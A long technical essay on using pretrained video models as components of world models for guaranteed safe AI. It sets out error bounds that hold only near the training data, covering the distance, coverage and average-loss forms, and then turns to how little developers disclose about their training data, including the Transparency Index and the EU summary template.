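# Unknown training data in pretrained models used as parts of a world model

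## Pretrained models as parts of a world model

Guaranteed safe AI is a family of proposals for deploying AI systems with a mathematical bound on how often they can break a stated safety rule. The bound comes from checking the system's behaviour against a world model, a mathematical description of how the environment responds to the system's actions. Engineers can write that description by hand for a thermostat, but they mostly cannot for a machine that works among people and ordinary household objects. A tempting substitute is a foundation model, a large model that its developer pretrained on broad data, such as video and text from the web, and that others adapt to many tasks. People outside the developer rarely know what those data contained, so it is hard to tell where the model's predictions are good enough to use in a proof.

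### World model, specification, verifier

The name and the definition come from *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024), a position paper whose seventeen authors include Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell. The paper argues that testers can find unsafe behaviour but cannot show that none is left. For example, a million miles without an intervention is evidence that a self-driving car has a low failure rate, but only while conditions stay the same. Human drivers may start to drive more aggressively around such cars once they get used to them.

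The proposed alternative to relying on testing alone has three components. A safety specification describes mathematically which effects are acceptable. A world model describes which effects the system's actions will have. A verifier proves, or at least bounds, how well the system meets the specification relative to the world model. Without a world model, a verifier can only check relations between inputs and outputs ("the controller never commands more than one metre per second"), but people care about outcomes ("the arm never bruises anyone"). Under the proposed definition, the world model should cover every future effect that matters to the specification and, where feasible, allow too many outcomes rather than too few.

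Every guarantee in this arrangement is conditional on the world model being accurate. Suppose a world model wrongly predicts that people always pull back their hands when a machine comes near. A verifier could then give a valid proof that a robot arm never hits anybody, but the real arm would hit a person who did not notice it coming.

Dalrymple and colleagues give a formula for a simple case, in which the specification covers n time steps and the world model is wrong with probability at most ε at each step. If a policy (the rule by which the system picks its actions) provably satisfies the specification in the model, it satisfies the specification in the real world with probability at least (1 − ε)ⁿ. At ten steps a second, a minute of work is 600 steps. With ε = 0.001 the formula gives 0.55, which is a weak guarantee. With ε = 0.00001 it gives 0.994. So the per-step error has to be tiny,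 and the claimed bound on it needs justification.

How good those grounds are depends on how the world model was made, and the paper ranks the possibilities by the safety each would give if it worked. A trained black-box simulator is near the bottom, at Level 1. Causal models that human experts have fully audited rank higher, and models with a formal proof that they are sound abstractions of physical law rank higher still. One system may mix levels, with rigorous models of its own sensors and weaker models of the people around it. A foundation model can therefore serve as only the part of the world model that nobody knows how to build otherwise.

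The UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA) has funded the proposal with public money through a programme called Safeguarded AI, which Dalrymple directed at first. *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025) explains that ARIA dropped a plan to fund specialised AI development for the approach in November 2025 because general models were acquiring the needed skills anyway. The programme now concentrates on tools for modelling and proof, with cybersecurity as the first application. Ammann, its current director, observes in *Safeguarded AI* that as machines take over the search for proofs, humans are left having to trust only the specifications and the surrounding assumptions. World models are still the hard part of what humans must trust, and *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) lists them among its research directions and calls them challenging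 to construct.

### A robot arm with one opaque line

Dalrymple and colleagues favour probabilistic programs as a language for world models. A probabilistic program makes random choices and can be conditioned on observations. Here is one, with illustrative numbers, for a robot arm that moves objects across a table while people reach over it.

```
def episode(policy, photo, force_reading):
    weight = sample(plausible_weights)            # of the object in the gripper
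    observe(force_reading, normal(9.8 * weight, 0.2))
    frames, arm = [photo], start_pose
    repeat 600 times:                             # one minute
        action = policy(frames)
        arm    = move(arm, action, weight) + normal(0, 0.001)
        scene  = sample(video_model(frames, arm)) # pretrained component
        frames = frames + [scene]
        if hits_person(scene, arm): return UNSAFE
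    return SAFE
```

In the first two lines, the program guesses the weight of the gripped object, which the arm's controller cannot observe, and favours guesses that fit a force sensor's reading. The `move` line is ordinary mechanics, since engineers know the arm's geometry and motors and have measured the millimetre or so of noise in its motion. In the next line, the pretrained component, a foundation model inside the world model, receives the camera frames so far and the arm's new position, and returns a probability distribution over what the camera will show a tenth of a second later. This component predicts everything else, including whether the mug slides, whether the bag of flour splits and whether the person reaches for the salt. The last test uses the predicted frame to determine whether the arm has struck someone.

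Robotics researchers write a world model as p(s′ | s, a), the probability of the next state s′ given the present state s and the action a; Mei, Yin and colleagues (2026), in *Robotic Video World Models*, use this notation in their survey of the field. The program above splits that probability into two factors:

p(s′ | s, a) = p_mechanics(arm′ | arm, a, weight) × p_component(scene′ | frames, arm′)

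A verifier must show that the program returns UNSAFE with probability below, for example, one in ten thousand for every starting photo in a permitted set. It can check the first factor against a textbook and a test bench. For the second, it can run the component millions of times or analyse the function its weights define, and with enough computing it can determine the program's probability of UNSAFE to any desired precision. These methods establish what the component outputs, but not that a real mug on a real table does the same.

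Dalrymple and colleagues answer the worry that the world is too complex to model by pointing out that every safety strategy relies on assumptions about the world, and that a world model at least makes them explicit. This is right for the `move` line, where an engineer can read the assumption and dispute it, but much less convincing for a call to a network with tens of billions of parameters, because the code states only the model's name.

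Other designs avoid the problem by giving the foundation model a different job. In *PoE-World* (2025), a language model writes many small programs, each covering one aspect of the environment, and a weighted product of them becomes the world model. People can read these programs even when the language model's training data is unknown. *Programmable World Model* (2026) and *Code World Model* (2026) use code to track the state of the world and a video model only to draw it. Explicit code also keeps a simulator's mistakes out of the evaluation. *World-Time Compute with Verified Code World Models* (2026) notes that in a learned environment "a policy's score picks up the simulator's error". But code can be this exact only where someone knows the rules to write down, and nobody has a short program for behavior such as a tired person reaching across a table.

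### Why builders want it anyway

Conventional physics simulators need a digital model of every object, and they handle cloth, liquids and people badly. Making the simulated pictures look enough like real camera images can take months of expert work. In contrast, a single video model trained on web data covers laptops, scissors, plush toys and hands without anyone writing the physics. Mei and colleagues give these reasons for the rapid adoption of video models in robotics. They also report that the models still generate futures that violate physics, with objects that appear, vanish or deform impossibly.

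Developers already use such models to evaluate machines. Waymo (2026) builds its driving simulator, the Waymo World Model, on Genie 3, a general model from Google DeepMind and the predecessor of *Genie 4*. Waymo adapted it to produce both camera and lidar output, and describes simulation as one of three pillars of its approach to "demonstrably safe AI". Waymo says most simulators in the industry learn only from a firm's own road data. Genie 3 was pretrained on a very large and varied set of videos, which lets Waymo simulate situations its fleet has never encountered, such as a tornado, a flooded cul-de-sac and an elephant on the road. The fleet therefore has no recordings of these situations to compare with the simulation.

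The evidence for the robot case is much better. In *Evaluating Gemini Robotics Policies in a Veo World Simulator*, Choromanski, Devin and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned Veo 2, Google DeepMind's general video model, on a large robotics dataset. They used it to predict how well eight versions of a policy would control a two-armed robot on five tabletop tasks, and compared the predictions with more than 1,600 trials on real robots. Under familiar conditions, the simulator ranked the policies correctly. The researchers also changed the scene with a coloured cloth, a distracting toy or an unfamiliar object to pick up. Across these kinds of change, predicted and real success rates for their best policy had a correlation of 0.86.

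They also used the simulator to look for unsafe behaviour. When told "Quick, grab the red block!", the simulated robot moved its gripper into contact with a human hand, and the team reproduced this on hardware with props. This case is very close to the running example, and the component succeeded in predicting a hazard before anyone's hand was near the machine.

A verifier also needs accurate probabilities, because a bound is a statement about probabilities. The simulator ranked the policies correctly, but its predicted success rates were consistently lower than the real ones. The simulated episodes lasted only eight seconds, and in one of them a new object appeared while the gripper was handling another. Even a simulator that is excellent for finding hazards can be useless for a guarantee, which requires that if no hazard appears in simulation, none exists at the real table.

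A third case is NVIDIA's OmniDreams simulator, which starts from the company's general Cosmos video model and adds training on 21,000 hours of driving. *NVIDIA OmniDreams* (Basant, Kar and colleagues, 2026) describes a loop in which a driving policy chooses an action, conventional software updates the state of the simulation, and the video model generates the next camera frames for the policy to act on. This is nearly the same design as the arm program, except that it simulates a car and conventional software handles more of the state. To test whether OmniDreams ranks driving policies correctly, NVIDIA compared four policies on 501 scenes and found the same order as in NuRec, a simulator that reconstructs scenes from recorded drives. The comparison did not include tests on real roads. NVIDIA argues that NuRec is a good stand-in for reality close to the recorded route, and that OmniDreams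 has the advantage of staying realistic far from it. The agreement therefore supports OmniDreams mainly near the recorded routes, not far from them, where NVIDIA claims the advantage.

In all three cases the builders know the data they added well, but it may be a small part of what shapes the predictions. Wang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Most of the Way There*, turned a video model with 33 billion parameters into a simulator for robot arms. They froze the original network and trained additional parameters, amounting to 0.34% of the model, on about 65 hours of robot video. The simulator ranked first on four of the five tracks of a benchmark that compares predictions with real robot runs. Someone who adopts a component like this can inspect the 65 hours of video, but most of what the component has learned about mugs, sleeves and gravity came from data that another company collected.

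### Corpus, distribution, support, uncertainty

"What the model was trained on" can mean several things. A model's training corpus is the finite collection of items its developer trained it on, across all stages, including pretraining and fine-tuning. Its contents are a matter of fact, and someone with access could in principle print them. Nvidia trained Cosmos 3, from the family behind OmniDreams, on 20 trillion tokens (the small units into which such models divide their data), including nearly a billion images and 400 million real and synthetic videos, according to Axios' *Nvidia expands AI push with Cosmos 3 world model* (2026). Developers differ a good deal in how much they disclose, and some corpora are closed to outsiders. *Back to the Features* (Baldassarre, Szafraniec and colleagues, 2025) describes a video predictor trained at Meta on a private pool of some 66 million uncurated clips.

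The training distribution is the probability distribution from which the corpus is assumed to have been drawn. Statisticians need this assumption to infer anything beyond the corpus. For example, if a model does well on many independent draws that it did not train on, it will probably do well on the next draw from the same distribution. Training support, in the basic sense, is the set of inputs that could have been drawn from this distribution, whether or not they were. A video of a particular blue mug on a table may be missing from the corpus and still fall inside the support, because the corpus has many videos of mugs on tables. A video of a steel arm passing a full pan behind a child on a stool may or may not fall inside it, and this is very hard to judge without the corpus.

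Epistemic uncertainty comes from a lack of data or knowledge, so more data could reduce it, unlike randomness in the world. Suppose the arm nudges a stack of cups, and the component gives a probability of 0.3 that the stack falls. The 0.3 may reflect randomness, if the training data held thousands of such nudges and about three stacks in ten fell for reasons no camera could pick up. It may instead reflect epistemic uncertainty, if the cups are of an unfamiliar kind that either always falls or never falls under such a nudge. In that case, 0.3 is the component's estimate of the probability that they always fall.

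The two cases give the same probability for a single nudge but different probabilities for ten. If the falls are independent chance events, the probability that all ten stacks fall is 0.3¹⁰, about six in a million. If the 0.3 reflects ignorance about the cups, that probability is still 0.3, because the same unknown fact decides every trial. The program above draws a fresh sample from the component at each step, so unless its builder represents the ignorance separately, the verifier will treat the ignorance as chance that averages out. Repeated failure then looks thousands of times less likely than it is, and a proof checker would find no mistake in the proof.

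Dalrymple and colleagues ask builders to represent, for each piece of a world model, the epistemic uncertainty about it and the domain in which it applies. They note that many machine-learning methods are prone to being confidently wrong in novel situations. For the `move` line, the domain is easy to state as a maximum load in kilograms and a maximum speed in metres per second. For the `video_model` line, the natural candidate is "inputs near the training data", because errors are expected to stay small there, but the user of the component does not have that data. The verifier can check the program, but this leaves open the question of which inputs it may assume the component predicts correctly, within a stated error.

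## Safety guarantees that hold only near the training data

The phrase "near the training data" is usable in a proof only after someone has stated which inputs count as near, how to measure the component's error on them, and how large that error may be. A support-restricted guarantee consists of these choices: a trusted region D, a measure of error, a bound ε and a failure probability δ. Its strictest form is:

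*With probability at least 1 − δ, error(z) ≤ ε for every input z in D.*

In the arm program, an input z consists of the camera frames so far and the arm's new position. The bound has a failure probability because deriving it requires an estimate from a finite sample, which may be unrepresentative. The guarantee does not limit the error outside D.

A verifier can use such a guarantee by adding one line to the program, just before the call to the video model:

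```
        if not in_region(frames, arm): return UNSAFE
```

Every episode that leaves the region now counts as a failure. If the verifier can still prove that UNSAFE is rare, the same proof shows that the arm rarely leaves the region where the component's error is small. However, the arm must avoid many harmless movements because they would take it out of the region.

Researchers derive such bounds from training data in three main ways. The distance form uses the distance between an input and the nearest training point, and it is the only one of the three that holds for every input in D. The coverage form compares the actions a planner chooses with the actions in the data. The average form bounds the mean loss over the training distribution.

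### Distance to the nearest training point

*Planning with Learned Dynamics* (Knuth, Chou and colleagues, 2020) derives a bound for robots that plan with a learned model of their own motion. The true dynamics f turn a state and a command into the next state, and g is the learned model of f. For a pair z of state and command, the model's error is E(z) = f(z) − g(z).

An error that is small at one point and changes slowly must also be small close by. A Lipschitz constant makes "slowly" exact. It is a number L such that, for any two inputs in D,

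‖E(z) − E(z′)‖ ≤ L‖z − z′‖

With L = 0.2, moving the input by one unit changes the error by at most 0.2. Now take a new input z and any training point z̄. Subtracting the error at the training point and adding it back changes nothing:

E(z) = [E(z) − E(z̄)] + E(z̄)

The length of a sum is at most the sum of the lengths, so

‖E(z)‖ ≤ ‖E(z) − E(z̄)‖ + ‖E(z̄)‖

The Lipschitz constant limits the first term on the right:

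‖E(z)‖ ≤ L‖z − z̄‖ + ‖E(z̄)‖

This holds for every training point in D, including the nearest. Let b be the largest distance from any input in D to its nearest training point, and let e be the largest error at any training point in D. Then, for every z in D,

‖E(z)‖ ≤ L·b + e

Knuth and colleagues illustrate this with a one-variable system whose learned model is a straight line. For inputs between −1 and 2, the error's Lipschitz constant is L = 0.1919, the largest gap is b = 0.3633 and the largest training error is e = 0.1161. The bound is 0.1919 × 0.3633 + 0.1161, or about 0.186, so the line's prediction is always within that distance of the true next state. Most of the bound comes from the training error. If the gap were twice as wide and L stayed the same, the bound would rise to about 0.256.

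L describes the model's error, not the dynamics. It can be small even when a robot responds very sharply to its commands, as long as the model captures that response. A model that fits well at the training points but oscillates between them has a large L.

The extra line in the arm program checks simulated states, while the real robot may be up to ε away from them and already outside D. Knuth and colleagues solve this problem for their robots. Their region is a union of balls of radius r around training points, so the error inside it is at most L·r + e. If L is below 1 and r is larger than e / (1 − L), then r is larger than this error bound. The planner can therefore keep every planned pair of state and command within r − ε of some training point, which leaves the real robot inside the ball even when the model is off by the full ε. They also derive conditions under which a feedback controller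 can keep the drift from building up by correcting it at each step.

Nobody can calculate L directly, because f is unknown. Knuth and colleagues estimate it from a second sample of true transitions, drawn independently from the region. They take many batches of random pairs, compute how steeply the error changes between the two points of each pair, and keep the steepest slope from each batch. According to extreme value theory, maxima over very large batches can follow only three families of distributions, and one of these, the reverse Weibull, has a finite upper limit. If the maxima fit that family, the upper limit equals L. The team fits the distribution, checks the fit with a standard statistical test, and adds a margin to the estimated limit so that the result is at least L with a chosen probability ρ.

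The method needs estimates of three Lipschitz constants, one for the error and two for parts of g that the controller uses. With ρ = 0.975 for each estimate, the stated probability that none is too low is 0.975³, or about 0.93. If none is, the bound holds for as long as the robot runs, so the probability for the whole guarantee does not decay with the number of steps as (1 − ε)ⁿ does.

A 7% chance of failure is far above the one in ten thousand in the arm example. Doubling all three margins would cut the stated probability from about 7% to about 0.01%. But in one experiment with a robot arm, the estimate of L was 0.087 and the margin was only 0.001, and it is hard to believe that so small a change makes a robot hundreds of times safer. The stated probability covers only the sampling noise in the fit. It leaves out the chance that the batches were too small for the theory to apply, that the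 test missed a poor fit, or that the error has a narrow spike between the sampled points.

The method works well where its assumptions hold. In an experiment with a simulated seven-joint industrial arm, the team trained the model on 2,475 transitions around an expert's movements and used 275 more to estimate L, which gave an error bound of 0.111. Over 25 runs, the arm strayed at most 0.038 from its planned path, compared with up to 1.265 using a planner without a trusted region. In another test, the arm had to move from below a table to above it. It reached the goal without a collision in all 20 plans that stayed within the trusted region, while a plan that ignored the region drove it into the table.

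Knuth and colleagues assume that the true dynamics are deterministic, which does not hold for a video model of people at a table. If one input can have two different outcomes, the slope between them is a difference divided by zero, and no finite L exists. The arm program's component predicts a distribution instead, but each training clip shows only one draw from the true distribution. If the component gave a probability of 0.3 that a person would reach for the salt, a single clip of the person reaching or not reaching would not be enough to measure the error in that probability. Even a complete copy of the training corpus would therefore not directly supply e.

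The gap b is also hard to keep small. For a simulated quadrotor with six state variables and six commands, the team used nine million training points to cover a small range of movements near hover. A camera frame has hundreds of thousands of pixel values, so no feasible collection of clips could cover all possible frames with only small gaps, unless the chosen distance ignores most of the differences between frames. The choice of distance therefore helps define which frames count as within the training data's support.

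The derivation does not depend on g having learned from the training points. It requires points in the region at which the error is known, and newly measured points would work just as well.

### How well the data cover the planner's actions

A planner can choose well with a model that is wrong about many things, as long as the model is right about the actions the planner has to compare. In *Plausible Videos Can Lead to Poor Decisions*, Kim, Santacatterina and colleagues (2026) use this to build CURE, a method that issues certificates for video world models. When a model fails, CURE helps to decide whether to reweight the training data, generate more imagined videos or collect new clips.

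Each training clip has a starting scene x, an action a, and a video of what followed. The behaviour policy π_b(a | x) is the probability that whoever recorded the clips took action a in scene x. A planner π uses the world model to generate a video for each candidate action, scores the videos, and favours actions with high scores. Its regret is the true score it loses, averaged over scenes, by not always taking the best action.

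Support enters through the density ratio between the planner and the data:

α_π(x, a) = π(a | x) / π_b(a | x)

If the planner always chooses a hard push that occurs in one clip out of 200, the ratio is 200. A large error on hard pushes then barely changes the average error over the clips, but it affects every action the planner chooses. If no clip contains a hard push, the ratio is infinite, and the clips give no direct evidence about what a hard push does.

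The regret bound follows in a few steps. Let μ(x, a) be the true expected score of an action, û(x, a) the score that the model predicts, and d = μ − û the model's error. Regret is the difference in true score between the best planner π* and the actual planner π. Replacing each true score with û + d splits it into a difference in predicted scores and a difference in errors. Multiplying by a density ratio turns an average over the clips into an average over a planner's choices, so the difference in errors equals the average over the clips of (α_π* − α_π) × d. The Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, which limits the average of a product, then gives

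regret(π) ≤ ε · ‖α_π* − α_π‖ + average of [û(x, a*) − û_π(x)]

Here ε is the root-mean-square error over the clips, ‖·‖ is the root mean square of the ratios' difference, a* is the truly best action, and û_π(x) is the model's predicted score for the planner's choice. Before computing ε, the team subtracts from d its average over the actions in each scene, because adding the same error to every action's score does not change which action scores highest.

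Nobody knows π*, so the certificate compares the planner with each fixed action b instead:

Cert_b = average of [û_π(x) − û(x, b)] − ε̂ · ‖α̂_b − α̂_π‖

The hats mark estimates. The ratios come from the training clips, and ε̂ comes from validation clips. The model passes if Cert_b is above −τ for every action b, which means that no fixed action should beat the planner by more than the tolerance τ.

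Some invented numbers show how much coverage matters. Suppose that the planner always takes an action found in half the clips, that the model predicts an advantage of 0.3 over always pushing left, and that ε̂ is 0.05. If a quarter of the clips contain a left push, the norm is √(0.5 × 2² + 0.25 × 4²), or about 2.4, so the deduction is 0.12 and the certificate is 0.18. If the model and its average error stay the same but only one clip in 200 contains a left push, the norm rises to about 14 and the deduction to 0.71, and the certificate falls to −0.41.

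CURE takes its reweighting method from ADIGen, which Kim, Zhu and colleagues (2026) developed in *Automatic, Debiased, and Invariant Counterfactual Generation under General Interventions* to predict the effects of interventions. Dividing by an estimate of π_b is unstable where the estimate is close to zero, so ADIGen fits the ratio directly by regression. Its theory also requires overlap, meaning that the ratio, raised to a power of at least two, must have a finite average over the data. In practice, the data must contain examples of whatever the planner might do. If the operators who recorded a robot arm always slowed it when somebody leaned in, no clip shows a fast arm beside a leaning person. Overlap then fails for that combination, and reweighting the existing clips cannot fix it.

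Kim, Santacatterina and colleagues tested the certificate on several tasks, including kicking a ball in a crosswind, pushing a block with a simulated arm, and pushing blocks across a table in simulation and on real robot video. Their main model has 28 million parameters, which let them repeat each result over 20 random seeds. In every task the behaviour policy mostly takes a default action. The share of clips with other actions sets the support level, which is high at 25%, partial at 5% and low at 0.5%. They scale regret so that the best available action scores 0 and a random one scores 1.

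In the simulated tabletop task, 22% of decisions passed the certificate. Their average regret was 0.06, against 0.38 for the others. Selecting the same share of decisions by the pixel accuracy of their videos picked out worse decisions, with an average regret of 0.49, against 0.26 for the rest. Some of the certificate's success comes from separating well-trained models from poorly trained ones. Its rank correlation with regret was −0.67 over all decisions, but −0.40 among the decisions of any one model. That is still much stronger than the within-model correlation for pixel accuracy, which was about −0.03.

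The share of passing decisions fell from 37% at high support to 25% at partial support and 4% at low support. Reweighting the clips cut regret by about a third at partial support, but left it above 0.7 at low support, where only new data reduced it substantially. Adding 300 clips of the missing actions lowered regret there from 0.73 to 0.29. The same number of clips from the old behaviour policy lowered it only to 0.38, as did clips chosen where the model was most uncertain.

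CURE's closest competitor was an ensemble lower bound, which runs ten world models and gives each action a pessimistic score. Averaged over four tasks, the ensemble's regret was 0.428, 0.236 and 0.127 at low, partial and high support, compared with 0.385, 0.178 and 0.107 for CURE. But CURE could generate up to 16 videos per action and the ensemble only 4. With the same limit of 4, CURE's regret was 0.385, 0.192 and 0.121, so the two methods are nearly equal at high support. The ensemble doesn't need an estimate of the behaviour policy, but it needs ten separate models, which someone who adopts a single large pretrained component does not have.

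The team also applied CURE to CogVideoX-2B, a pretrained video generator whose training data nobody outside its developer knows. Decisions that passed had a regret of 0.016, against 0.245 for the rest. This certificate almost certainly describes the team's own clips, not the corpus on which the developer pretrained CogVideoX. The team defines the behaviour policy, the density ratios and the error in terms of clips with recorded actions, and it reports the CogVideoX correlation within each support level, which it set through the mix of actions in its own clips. Ordinary web videos have no behaviour policy in this sense, because they do not come with a list of possible actions and a record of the one taken.

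A user can compute the certificate without the pretraining corpus, because pretraining affects it only through the model's measured error on the validation clips. However, the bound is an average over scenes like those in the clips. The density ratio corrects for a change of actions, not for a change of scene, such as a different kitchen. There is a version for single decisions, but it uses the same average error ε̂, so it can mislead in a scene where the model is unusually inaccurate.

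Low regret also doesn't guarantee safety. A planner with zero regret takes the best action on its list, but that action will still move the arm into somebody's hand if every action on the list does. Regret only compares actions, so it gives the verifier no bound on the probability of UNSAFE.

### Average loss over the training distribution

*Prompts Generalize with Low Data* (2025) describes generalisation bounds as guarantees on a model's expected performance on unseen data, usually calculated from its performance on the training data. Finzi, Kapoor and colleagues (2025), in *Compute-Optimal LLMs Provably Generalize Better With Scale*, start from one of the simplest. With probability at least 1 − δ over the draw of n independent training examples,

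expected loss ≤ training loss + Δ · √( (B ln 2 + ln(1/δ)) / 2n )

where Δ is the range of the loss and B is the number of bits needed to write down the compressed model. Compression matters because training selects one model out of many after looking at the data. A single model fixed in advance is very unlikely to do well on many examples by luck, but among a huge number of candidates some will. At most 2^B models have a description of exactly B bits, so a small B limits the number of chances for luck.

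This bound is vacuous when applied directly to a large language model, meaning that it exceeds the largest possible loss. For a model with a billion parameters, compressed to 4 bits each, and ten million independent training documents, the square root is about 12, so the bound permits a loss about 12 times the largest possible one.

Finzi and colleagues get a useful number by counting tokens, which are far more numerous than documents. Tokens in a document depend on one another, so the team bounds a different average. It keeps every context in the training data as it is, imagines redrawing only the next token from the true distribution, and averages the model's loss over these redraws. The main quantity in the resulting bound is the compressed size of the model per training token,

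C ≈ (parameters / tokens) × bits per parameter × ln 2

and the largest term in the gap between training loss and expected loss is C times the loss of random guessing. For a typical model with 20 training tokens per parameter, 3 bits per parameter and a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, C is about 0.1. The whole gap comes to about 1.8 nats per token, a nat being the unit of loss when logarithms are natural. The training loss is around 2 nats, so the guarantee is an expected loss of at most 3.8, compared with 11 for random guessing. To evaluate the bound on real models, the team needed both the training checkpoints and the complete training data, so it chose the open Pythia models and the Pile, the public dataset behind them.

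*Requential Coding* (Qiu, Finzi and colleagues, 2026) gives the strongest bounds of this kind for billion-parameter language models. Its method compresses a model by recording how to train it again. A student model generates candidate training samples from its own predictions, and a teacher model trained on real data selects which ones the student trains on. The description of the student consists only of these selections, which take few bits to record where the student and teacher already agree. Its length does not depend on the number of parameters, and for models trained with the best balance of size and data, it is close to one bit per parameter. The bound gets tighter as models grow, and it is tighter than the bound for an idealised 4-bit compression that loses no accuracy.

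The guarantee applies to the student, not to the teacher it learned from. Computing the guarantee requires running the joint training and taking the loss and the number of tokens from the real training data. If the developer has saved the teacher's checkpoints, this adds about a third to the computation of an ordinary training run. A user who has only the finished model cannot compute the guarantee.

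Other approaches give weaker numbers or apply to narrower tasks. *Sparse Semantic Dimension as a Generalization Certificate for LLMs* (2026) measures complexity by the internal features a model uses rather than by its parameters. With a calibration sample of 200,000, the upper bound on loss is 14.84 bits for GPT-2 Small and 13.60 bits for Gemma-2B, compared with 15.62 and 17.97 for random guessing. With a sample of 32,000, the bound for GPT-2 Small rises to 20.11 bits, which is worse than random guessing and therefore vacuous. *Tight PAC-Bayes Generalisation Guarantees for Large Language Model Judges* (2026) applies bounds from the same family to language models used as judges.

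Even a very tight bound on average loss guarantees little about any particular input. Suppose a component errs on at most one input in a thousand, averaged over its training distribution, and scenes with a robot arm near a child make up one in 100,000 of that distribution. The component could err on every such scene, and these errors would account for only a hundredth of the errors the bound allows. In general, if the average error is R and a group of inputs has probability p, the error within the group can be as large as R/p. When R is larger than p, the bound permits an error on every member of the group. Without the density of the training distribution, a verifier does not know p.

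The guaranteed gap is also too large for the arm program. Even if a language model's training loss were already as low as the randomness of text allows, a gap of 1.8 nats would permit its predicted probabilities to be off by as much as 0.95 on average, according to Pinsker's inequality, which uses excess loss to bound the difference between probabilities. To guarantee the per-step error of 0.00001 that the arm needed, the same inequality would require an excess loss of at most 0.0000000002 nats, which tighter compression will not achieve soon.

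Finzi and colleagues also point out that their bound applies to predicting the next token in contexts from the training data, not to the quality of longer generated text. A simulator depends on generation, and after the first call, the arm program's component works from frames it produced itself.

The table lists the facts about data that each form needs.

| Ingredient | Distance form, Knuth and colleagues | Coverage form, CURE | Average form, Finzi and colleagues |
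|---|---|---|---|
| The points | Location of every training point used to build the region | Scenes and recorded actions in the clips | Every token with its context, or a random sample of them, and the total number |
| Their true outcomes | Exact next state at each point, without randomness | Score of the real video that followed each action | The token that actually came next |
| The density | Not needed | Probability of each action in each scene | Not needed for the average; needed for any claim about a particular group of inputs |
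| Independence of samples | Needed for the second sample, which estimates L | Needed for the clips | Not needed between tokens; each token must be a draw from the true distribution given its context |
| What the bound covers | Every input in the region | Regret against fixed actions, averaged over scenes like those in the clips | Loss averaged over the training contexts |

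## What developers disclose about training data

An outsider who wants to compute any of these bounds from training data needs facts that only the developer knows firsthand. Some developers publish the whole corpus, many publish a short summary, and others publish almost nothing.

Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026) name these conditions in *Agentic AIs Are the Missing Paradigm for Out-of-Distribution Generalization in Foundation Models*. A training distribution is fully observable if a representative sample of it is available, partially observable if only summary statistics or an unrepresentative subset are available, and unobservable if no sample is available. The last two definitions overlap, because a distribution for which only summary statistics are available fits both. The term "unobservable" is best reserved for cases where outsiders have neither a sample nor summary statistics.

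Full observability doesn't require a developer to release its complete corpus, so it can leave rare content undetected. Suppose a developer released a million clips drawn at random from its corpus, and none showed a robot arm near a child. We could be 95% confident that such clips make up less than three in a million of the corpus, because if the share were higher, a sample of that size would almost always contain at least one. A corpus of 400 million videos, the number used to train Cosmos 3, could still contain nearly 1,200 of them.

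The classes and the team's definition of an out-of-distribution input both apply to each stage of training separately. One component can therefore fall into two classes. For example, the builders of the robot simulator in *Most of the Way There* took another company's pretrained network and trained it further on their own robot video. Wang and colleagues note that pretraining data are often only partly observable or not observable at all, especially for proprietary language and video models.

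Among current models, the open language models OLMo and Apertus have fully or almost fully observable training data. The training data of GPT-6 Astra and Gemini 3 Pro is partially observable, since OpenAI and Google publish summaries of it but no sample. The video generators Veo 3.1 and Sora 2 come closest to having unobservable training data.

### The Transparency Index

*The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) scored 13 companies on 100 indicators of what they make public. The average score was 40.69, down from 58 in 2024 and close to the 2023 average of 37. Training data was among the most opaque areas, along with training compute and the use and impact of models after release.

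The fall partly reflects changes to the index. Stanford CRFM added indicators and made several others stricter, according to the index's website, *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025). It also scored four companies for the first time, and they got 32, 26, 14 and 14. Without them, the average would have been about 49. But some of the decline is real, because a few companies stopped publishing information they used to publish. AI21 Labs, for example, disclosed its training compute and energy use in 2024 but not in 2025.

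Twenty of the 100 indicators concern data, including the top five sources for each way of acquiring it, the mix of subject areas, and whether outsiders can get access. IBM scored 95 overall, which shows that extensive disclosure is commercially viable. Releasing a model's weights doesn't reliably mean disclosing its training data. DeepSeek and Alibaba let anyone download their models, but they scored 32 and 26.

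According to Wan and colleagues, no company adequately discloses how much its training data overlap with the evaluations it reports. A good score on a public set of videos may therefore show only that the model was trained on those videos. This matters even to a verifier who has given up on examining the training data and only wants to test the component.

### The European template

The EU's AI Act requires providers of general-purpose AI models to publish a "sufficiently detailed summary" of their training content. They must use the form in the European Commission's *Explanatory Notice and Template for the Public Summary of Training Content* (2025), which the Commission calls a common minimal baseline.

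For each modality (text, image, audio, video), the provider ticks one of three size ranges. The ranges for video are under 10,000 hours, 10,000 to a million hours, and over a million hours. The middle range for text runs from a billion to ten trillion tokens, a factor of 10,000. The provider also names each public dataset that makes up more than 3% of the public data it used in any one modality, and lists the top 10% of the domains it scraped, by content size. Smaller firms may list the top 5% or 1,000 domains, whichever is fewer. Licensed data, user data and synthetic data need only brief descriptions.

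The European Commission states that the template does not require "the exact mix and composition of data sources". The advocacy group Open Future recounts in *A Step Forward, But Not Far Enough* that it proposed requiring precise figures for size and composition, but that the AI Office, the Commission's enforcement body, settled for broad ranges. The list of domains is also ambiguous. Bertuzzi (2025) reported in *EU's core data-disclosure requirement for AI models sparks confusion* that developers could not tell whether to count the top 10% of domains separately for each modality or across all of them together. If they count everything together in bytes, video sites could crowd most text sites off the list.

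These choices fit the template's main purpose, which is to help copyright holders and others enforce their rights. The Commission also mentions people whose personal data a developer used, firms that want to judge how diverse the data are, and researchers who study a model's limitations and risks. The researchers' work is closest to safety assessment, but a list of domains is far less useful to them than to a copyright holder who wants to know whether a developer scraped a news site. A large video site hosts both cooking lessons and car crashes, so researchers can't tell from its domain name which kinds of video a developer used.

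A comparison with the ingredients of a support-restricted guarantee makes the difference plain.

| What a guarantee may need | What the template asks for |
|---|---|
| Location of the training points | Names of large public datasets and of the top 10% of scraped domains |
| Measured true outcomes at those points | Nothing |
| Density of the training distribution | One of three size ranges per modality, without the mix of sources |
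| Rule for selecting the data | Crawler names, purposes and dates, but not selection meant to improve the model's capability |

### What developers have filed

Developers often disclose less in their filings than the template calls for. OpenAI's *Public Summary of Training Content for GPT-6 Astra* (2026) reports more than ten trillion tokens of text and more than a million hours of video. The model received some of the video as transcripts, captions or metadata, so the number of hours does not show how much footage it processed. The only public dataset OpenAI names is Common Crawl, a web archive with many dated versions, and the summary does not specify a version. OpenAI gives categories such as patent repositories and "region-specific portals" instead of domain names.

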